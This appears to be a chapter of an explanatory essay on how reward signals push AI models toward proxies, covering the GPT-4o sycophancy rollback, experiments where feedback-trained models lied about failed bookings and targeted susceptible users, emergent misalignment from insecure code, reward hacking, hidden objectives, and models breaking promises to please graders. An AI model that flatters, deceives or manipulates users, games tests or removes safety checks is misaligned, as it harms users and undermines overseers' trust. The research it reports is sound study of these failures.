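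### How several small changes tipped the balance

OpenAI combines many reward signals when it trains a model. These include signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight each signal gets affects how the trained model behaves.

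The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had also seen memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

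Thumbs data can be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, such as a program not running. Developers learn less from a thumbs-up. The person who clicks it is judging an answer to her own question, as the voters in Chatbot Arena did, and those voters were poor at spotting undeserved agreement. She usually sees only one answer, so she can't notice that another would have included a calculation. She also clicks before she has acted on the advice, so the café owner could give a thumbs-up to praise for her plan in April and run out of savings in December.

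Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the original rewards score a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.2 points in favour of flattery. The frank answer still scores 0.3 points higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher after all three. If 30% of a model's answers are flattering before this stage of training, the reweighting formula at strength 3 gives a final share of 9% under the original rewards, 15% with one change and 37% with all three. Developers who tested each change separately would see only small increases in flattery.

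OpenAI has never published the actual weights of its reward signals, or an experiment that trains the same model with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also didn't explain what its primary reward signal measured. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much users' ratings contributed to the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, which is a simpler explanation than the public one.

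It is also unclear how new this kind of training was, but users' approval had probably influenced GPT-4o before April, and the update gave it more influence. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), mentioned thumbs feedback as part of how the company ordinarily teaches its models. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions with a lot of this training showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

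### Why the tests missed it

Before launching a new model, OpenAI tests it on sets of prepared questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and runs safety tests that mostly concern malicious users. Expert staff also talk to the model. Finally, in an A/B test, the company gives it to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

The offline evaluations of the April update looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B tests looked good too, because the people who tried the model liked it. Only the expert testers had doubts, and some thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

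Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version went too far in validating users and keeping them talking. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

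The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs reward because both measured users' approval. A model that learned in training to win approval it doesn't deserve will also win it in the test. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a test that could give an answer a low score even when the user loved it. Anthropic had developed one such test, an evaluation for sycophancy, in 2022.

Many users nevertheless complained as soon as the update reached everyone. People may enjoy compliments at first but stop believing them when they get too many. This explanation fits OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Most users may also still have been happy with the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been better than average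 at noticing flattery.

### Two readings of the same four days

People who expect training to produce proxies predicted something close to this incident. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, a reward signal that discouraged it and staff who could recognise it. Users' approval still outweighed these safeguards, first in training and then when the company went with the A/B results over its testers' doubts. Nothing suggests that the model failed to understand the rule.

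Optimists can answer that the earlier mix of rewards worked better. If OpenAI's assessment is right, the company already had a way to limit flattery and accidentally weakened it. People noticed within days, and OpenAI restored the old version. This is roughly how Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize expect developers to deal with sycophancy.

The version that OpenAI restored had the same fault to a lesser degree, though. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that these updates included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding.

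The milder flattery was harder to notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT kept agreeing uncritically with some people throughout the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. But they give us reason to doubt that users will catch such problems quickly, because the people most affected by flattery may be the least likely to complain about it.

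Users' approval pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, but how far it moved depended on other rewards that OpenAI had chosen and could change. The incident is therefore better evidence of which way approval pushes a model than of how the model must turn out after training.

### When some users reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the update, describes an experiment in which user feedback was the main influence on training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model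 on both, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

They used about 128,000 different openings, divided among four kinds of request:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to gambling, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them.
- Users who wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event tended to give low ratings if the model admitted that its booking tool had failed, as it always did.
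- Users who were considering a risky activity for the first time asked for advice, and had a good experience if they went ahead.
- Users with strong political opinions asked political questions.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except some about risky activities. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political opinions, and left out the drawbacks of risky activities. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. Google Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour.

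Realistically, not everyone seeking therapy would reward such replies. In another version of the experiment, most users gave harmful encouragement low ratings, and only a minority responded well. The model received notes on each user's background and character. Even when the susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, it learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

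Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. If the model encourages everyone, its average rating changes by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88

But if the model encourages only the susceptible users, the average rises by 0.02 × 3, or 0.06. The gain is small, but the other 98% of users don't offset it, because they never see those conversations. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets its highest score by treating them differently.

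In the main experiment, the notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues then removed this hint and made half of the users susceptible. When the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to judge from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

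The experiment with colours shows that a model can learn to exploit people without understanding what makes them vulnerable. It can learn to associate red with high ratings, which fits the idea that training produces separate habits with different triggers. However, a model trained only on giving advice about risky activities also consistently lied about failed bookings. A general tendency to say whatever keeps users satisfied would explain this better than a habit of recommending risks.

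The model's explanations did little to identify its motive. When the researchers asked a trained model to write down its reasoning privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers. If it doesn't, a model shaped by training to win approval could sincerely describe itself as caring.

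The researchers tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples were three-quarters of the data, but it did make the models look better on standard tests. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

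Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Scores on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests often didn't change, even though the models had learned to deceive users or encourage dangerous behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A sycophancy test might well have detected the GPT-4o update's indiscriminate flattery, but it could still miss a model that flatters only the users who reward it.

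Thumbs-up data is riskier in this respect than ratings from paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. Users reveal a lot about themselves in a conversation, and a model with memory can also draw on what they revealed in earlier ones.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and some were artificial. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try something dangerous aren't usually happier afterwards with the adviser who recommended it. The researchers didn't test their models on real users, which would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a few real people give such feedback. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many people do or how strongly their ratings would influence a commercial model. OpenAI also combined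 thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with other rewards, whereas in most of these experiments nothing in training counteracted the users' ratings.

### Return visits as a measure of usefulness

OpenAI also measured whether people came back to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used it, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Engineers had produced many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees said, and OpenAI released that candidate.

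OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is often true, since someone who gets a wrong answer about her taxes may not ask again. But visits can also increase because the advice is bad. An honest answer might persuade the café owner to drop her plan and stop visiting, while praise might bring her back for weeks. A 30-day measure would then rate the flattering model as more useful.

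OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use wasn't always a good sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because people who were already lonely or unhappy may have used it more. In either case, a company could be wrong to count their frequent visits as success.

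Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe return visits as a way of choosing between finished models, not as a reward in training. Choosing among a few candidates shapes a model less than reinforcement learning does, but the effect can accumulate if a company repeats the choice with every update. The people building the next candidate also know which measure decided the last choice, and may try to improve on it.

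After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would revise how it used feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, because the café owner will be better able to judge the advice once her café has opened. But she may have stopped using ChatGPT by then, so OpenAI would have to ask former users as well as current ones. Long-term satisfaction is also a form of approval, and a user who has been flattered for a year might be very satisfied.

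The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users before the end of the year.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it measured

OpenAI changed its launch process more clearly than its training rewards. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward.

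In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. After an outcry, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

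OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because use had fallen. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company involving users who had died by suicide, had breakdowns or suffered other serious harm. Yet one man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. The same warmth may have helped some people and harmed others, so OpenAI couldn't fix the problem just by making the model as cold as possible.

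OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds from the previous model. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and simulated conversations may not include every problem that occurs in real ones.

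Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London independently reached a similar conclusion, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports. They invented a man called Lee, who becomes increasingly convinced that he is living in a simulation, and played him in conversation with five models over 116 turns. GPT-4o agreed that a malevolent entity was living in Lee's mirror and suggested a paranormal investigator. GPT-5.2 refused to help Lee write to his family about his theories and instead drafted a message telling them he was struggling.

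Of the five models, only GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe, while those from Google and xAI did badly. Luke Nicholls, who led the study, concluded that developers' choices were at fault, not the technology. This partly supports the optimists, since it suggests that developers can train a model not to humour delusions. But the study used only one imaginary patient, and a model may have learned to recognise signs of psychosis without becoming more honest about other things, such as users' business plans.

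OpenAI has since published a broader test, MentalHealthBench, with 1,215 synthetic conversations that range from everyday worries to emergencies. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the marking criteria, so a reply can lose points even if the user would have liked it. Some criteria cover whether a reply checks the user's beliefs against reality. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models to mark the replies and published the results.

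On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). Its score on MentalHealthBench fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about one point. These losses may have nothing to do with flattery, since the update also changed the length of the answers. OpenAI did not publish figures comparing how much the two versions flatter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one flatters less.

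## Whether human-like goals survive later training

Training on thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o less like a helpful adviser and more like a flatterer, but both are familiar human types. Developers now do much of their training with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a person checks the model's work. After enough of this training, the human concepts from pretraining might still govern what a model does, or they might have been replaced by something with no human counterpart.

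### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, three Anthropic researchers make the best-developed case that human concepts still govern an AI system's behaviour after post-training (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They argue that a network can't predict text about people without modelling those people. Suppose Linda, in a story, asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To predict the next line, the network has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and accounts of other AI systems. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its traits. On this view, someone who uses Claude is mostly interacting with the Assistant, and the network is more like the character's author.

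Some odd behaviour is easier to explain if the model is acting as a character drawn from human writing. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it finished the thought with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AI in stories. Such a character could plausibly say either of these things, but it is hard to think of a reward that would have taught a model to say them.

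Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give the response in it. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that person. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, as a person living in the nineteenth century might.

Suppose training rewards a model for praising the café owner's bad plan. People who praise bad plans include flatterers and salesmen, but also loyal friends who haven't checked the numbers. All of them have human goals, so the reward hardly changes the chance that the model's goal is human-like. But they would behave very differently in other situations. The salesman might also mislead the owner about a loan, while the friend would tell her the truth as far as he knew it. If the persona selection model is right, rewarding one kind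 of bad answer can therefore change the model's behavior well beyond answers of that kind.

### How insecure code produced a villain

In an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired with answers whose code contained security holes. Afterward, the model said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

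Bayes' rule, applied to characters instead of goals, gives a rough idea of how it could happen:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | character)

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the Assistant is a careful programmer with probability 0.98, a careless one with probability 0.019 and a saboteur with probability 0.001. When a user asks for ordinary code, they leave a security hole in 2%, 20% and 90% of cases respectively. After five insecure answers in a row, we multiply each one's initial probability by its chance of giving those five answers, which gives about 3 × 10^−9, 6 × 10^−6 and 6 × 10^−4. The saboteur's share of the total is about 99%, so its probability has risen from 0.1% to about 99%. Saboteurs also mean harm when they aren't programming, so the model's other answers become more harmful too.

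If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security, all three programmers would have written it, so the code would not be evidence of which one was writing. Experiments support this reasoning. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Researchers call this way of wording the requests inoculation prompting.

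The calculation is only an analogy, and Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as pure updating of this kind is somewhat too strong. But the calculation also suggests that a few bad examples among many good ones should do less damage. With the same invented figures, a half-insecure dataset favours the careless programmer, because a saboteur would rarely write the secure half. A three-quarters-insecure dataset favours the saboteur again. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar threshold in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). GPT-4o became mildly malicious when insecure code made up 75% of the data. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough.

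They also got the effect by training on wrong advice about law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. In another experiment, they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers instead of training it on examples. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how a malicious person talks than thousands of written answers do. The model became malicious anyway, which suggests that the pattern was already in the model before this training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

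Wang and colleagues then looked for the pattern inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that most affected malicious behaviour responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model talked like a comic-book villain. When they weakened it in the malicious versions, those models behaved less maliciously.

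So a narrow change in training greatly changed the model's apparent goal, but the character it took on was a familiar kind of fictional villain. The change was also easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. This fits a change of character better than the destruction of everything the model had learned about human values. But if 120 examples can restore a character, a modest number of bad examples may be able to displace it.

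In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the villain persona to its sources. They found similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most strongly. Many were about fictional villains, domination and coercive control, while others were merely sarcastic.

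Fine-tuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent rather than villainous. But GPT-4o-mini also used the documents to write new pairs of requests and answers. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 stayed coherent but gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for pairs based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the Assistant's role rather than create a new one.

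The models' real training data are secret, so the researchers searched a public collection that probably resembles them, and the network may not have learned a feature from the documents that activate it. They also can't tell whether the question-and-answer format made the difference or something about text written by a model. Still, the experiment suggests that pretraining on text with many villains is not enough to make an assistant act like one. The same may be true of flattery. Pretraining text contains many flatterers, but the Assistant may only start to flatter people after training on examples of it doing so. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that social sycophancy rose most during fine-tuning on example answers.

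### Who is playing the part

Yudkowsky and Soares think that this way of talking confuses a model with the role it plays. On another page of their online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they repeat the point they made with the sober actress, saying that a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. They point to chatbots that feed users' delusions, even though the same chatbots will say, when asked in the abstract, that doing this is harmful. They again suspect a tangle of drives, which here might include drives toward a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat rhythm in the replies.

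They concede that a model six hours into a conversation with a disturbed user may instead fail to use knowledge that it can use in other contexts. The persona selection model offers a version of this explanation. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The direction exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can push a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and it then behaves less like an assistant. If this happens with delusional users, the model has drifted into a different human role, such as a fellow believer, and no alien drive is needed to explain its behaviour.

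But Marks and colleagues aren't sure that characters explain everything either. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is what AI researchers jokingly call a shoggoth, an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. The possibility between these matters most for proxies. Suppose developers train a model to maximise user engagement. The network might learn a simple routine that keeps changing characters until one of them holds the user's attention. The café owner would get a frank accountant first, then an enthusiastic friend as soon as she seemed bored. Each character may be sincere, and neither wants to keep her talking, but the system as a whole pursues engagement, a proxy that nothing in it wants.

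One experiment suggests that after post-training, the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, an easy question about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water. They stopped just before the user announced the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the text. It wrote the result that led to the dice question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained network behind it, tested on many versions of this message, typically gave both results about equal probability. A shoggoth with similar preferences would explain the difference, but so would a network that applies the Assistant's traits too widely, and the researchers don't think the experiment settles which explanation is right.

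Marks and colleagues are also unsure how long the persona selection model will stay accurate. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning from random starting weights, with no human games to copy, so a system can pursue a goal effectively without a human character. But training tends to reuse what a network already has, including the people it learned to simulate. This tendency may weaken as post-training grows, or as tasks become less like anything people write about, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not found that the persona selection model became a worse guide to how assistants behave, though they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

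### What a model learns from cheating

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to write programs while an automatic grader scored its outputs. The grader did not detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time. A second copy, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, hardly ever did.

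Neither copy gave any malicious answers to the questions that had revealed the villain character. But the cheating copy was more likely to confidently give answers that would have required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of cheating changed it in the same direction. Its toxic feature also became more active, though less so than in the malicious versions. This behaviour best fits the character of an employee who cuts corners and covers it up.

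MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding. They showed much less of this wider misbehaviour when the task instructions presented cheating as acceptable, even though they still learned to cheat.

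In inoculation prompting, the training prompt permits the bad behaviour being rewarded, which makes the model less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. This result is good evidence that what a model learns from a reward depends on what the rewarded behaviour implies about the character it is playing, and that we can predict the outcome by interpreting the situation as we would for a person. It would be surprising if permission had this effect on a model with alien goals.

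However, inoculation prompting requires developers to know in advance what kind of cheating their tasks allow. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partial fix that can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model seems fixed until the trigger appears.

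A model that cheats on tests could still have learned only a collection of separate tricks. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an earlier paper led by Marks, describes the nearest thing to a model built to have a proxy as its goal. The researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, and it also exploited biases that it had not been trained to exploit. Separate habits would not have carried over to new biases, so the model seems to have learned something closer to "do whatever reward models like".

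Researchers deliberately trained the model to have this goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it. But it does remove one reason to doubt Cotra's account of models that aim at high ratings, which is that such a goal might be too abstract for training to teach. The experiment is also somewhat encouraging for developers, because Wang and colleagues note that some of the teams trying to find out what was wrong with the model used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

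### Putting better characters into the training text

If post-training selects among characters a model learned in pretraining, developers could add better characters to the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. The remaining two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written as news stories, lectures, research papers and film plots.

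The researchers then described situations to each model and offered it two actions in each. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
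|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked just as well in situations the documents hadn't covered. But the first model scored close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it had only a slight preference between the two actions. The good examples may have given a preference to a model that would otherwise hardly have had one, which is easier than replacing an existing preference.

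All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on example answers and the same training on preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of this benefit, so developers wouldn't have to start again to get it. General ability fell by at most four percentage points.

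After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This fits poorly with the simple idea that models become what they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, flattery might be easier to train out of a model that represents it very distinctly, provided the trainers can recognise it.

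These were small models, and their post-training included no long reinforcement learning on tasks, where a good character would be hardest to preserve. The test also included only choices with a clear right answer. A story in which an AI declines to seize power gives a model a clear example to follow, but it would take different stories to teach it how blunt a good adviser should be with someone who is excited about her café.

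In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting all the training text as the experiences of a single narrator, who might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather instead of an encyclopedia. They hope that values and skills learned together would be hard to separate later. The paper includes no experiments, and because existing models would do the rewriting, their own close substitutes for human values could end up on every page.

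Developers can also keep repairing models after training. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. Such work could make repairs take much less effort, but somebody still has to name each failure and find a way to measure it.

### Working for the grader

Long training on tasks seems to have made some models pay more attention to how they are scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. A version of the post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that during capabilities training, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, ability tests and games. In a discussion of the post, one reply adds that models often reason just as much about the grader when the request is as ordinary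 as fixing bugs.

A model can think about a grader without serving it, just as students who ask what will be in the exam may also want to learn the subject. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines the published transcripts sceptically and quotes two caveats from the research: successful reward hacking stayed very rare over this stretch of training, and metagaming is not harmful in itself.

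To test whether the grader's preferences change what a model does, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took saved versions of o3 from partway through its training and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and act accordingly.

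They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. When the copies were made from a version from early in training, the one that had learned that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other 24%. When they were made from a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

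The researchers used harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, to test whether later versions simply absorb documents better and would follow anyone's preferences more closely. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to users and developers tended to rise during training. When the documents gave two other authorities, such as users and developers, conflicting preferences, the results changed comparatively little.

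Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to defer to the grader. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 in a copy trained to cheat on tests. The copy also deferred to the grader on things other than cheating.

None of the saved versions of o3 had been through safety training, so users never had access to them. The released o3 scored lower in a related experiment, and a commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* suggests later safety training may explain this. But that training might only have taught the model that graders reward loyalty to users. Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't show whether a model follows the grader because it values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

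Similar behaviour may already matter outside the laboratory. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how they were scored.

The automatic grader therefore looks like another proxy, alongside the rater's approval. What it rewards depends little on human data, but the idea of a grader is human. People have written a great deal about examiners, inspectors and bosses, and about candidates who study the mark scheme instead of the subject. A model that breaks a promise because it expects better marks is behaving like one of those candidates. On present evidence, heavy training on tasks has not given models goals outside the human range, but it has strengthened a human goal that their developers didn't intend.

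A model that tries to satisfy a grader could still end up further from what people want than one that tries to please a rater, because a program that exploits a faulty test may be of no use to anyone, while flattery has to please somebody. Most requests also come with no grader, and Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then ties such a model to its developers' intentions. If it treated the café owner's question as another task with an unseen grader, the answer she got would depend on the grader it imagined.

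## How much a near miss would cost

If a model aims for the café owner's approval instead of her well-being, she could lose her savings. Yudkowsky and Soares think a difference this small could make humanity lose almost everything if the system were powerful enough to reshape the world. They worry that a system that pursues its goal hard enough will sacrifice anything the goal leaves out.

### When a goal leaves something out

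*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. The attributes depend on limited resources, so eventually one can rise only if another falls. The person can't change the world herself, so she has to give a robot a goal, which can include only some of the attributes. The robot then raises its score on that goal as far as possible, regardless of what else she wants.

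If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute further.

That needn't be a disaster, but the paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, however low a level of welfare you name, the person will end up at or below it if that attribute can fall far enough.

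Suppose an assistant divides ten units of effort between making its answers pleasant (p) and accurate (a), and its developers reward only pleasantness. Let users' welfare be ln p + ln a, so each extra unit of either helps less than the one before, and no amount of pleasantness makes up for a total lack of accuracy.

| Effort on pleasantness | Effort on accuracy | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
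| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999999 | 0.000001 | −11.51 |

The answers become more pleasant at every step, but welfare rises and then falls without limit. Developers who looked only at the early results would think the reward was working.

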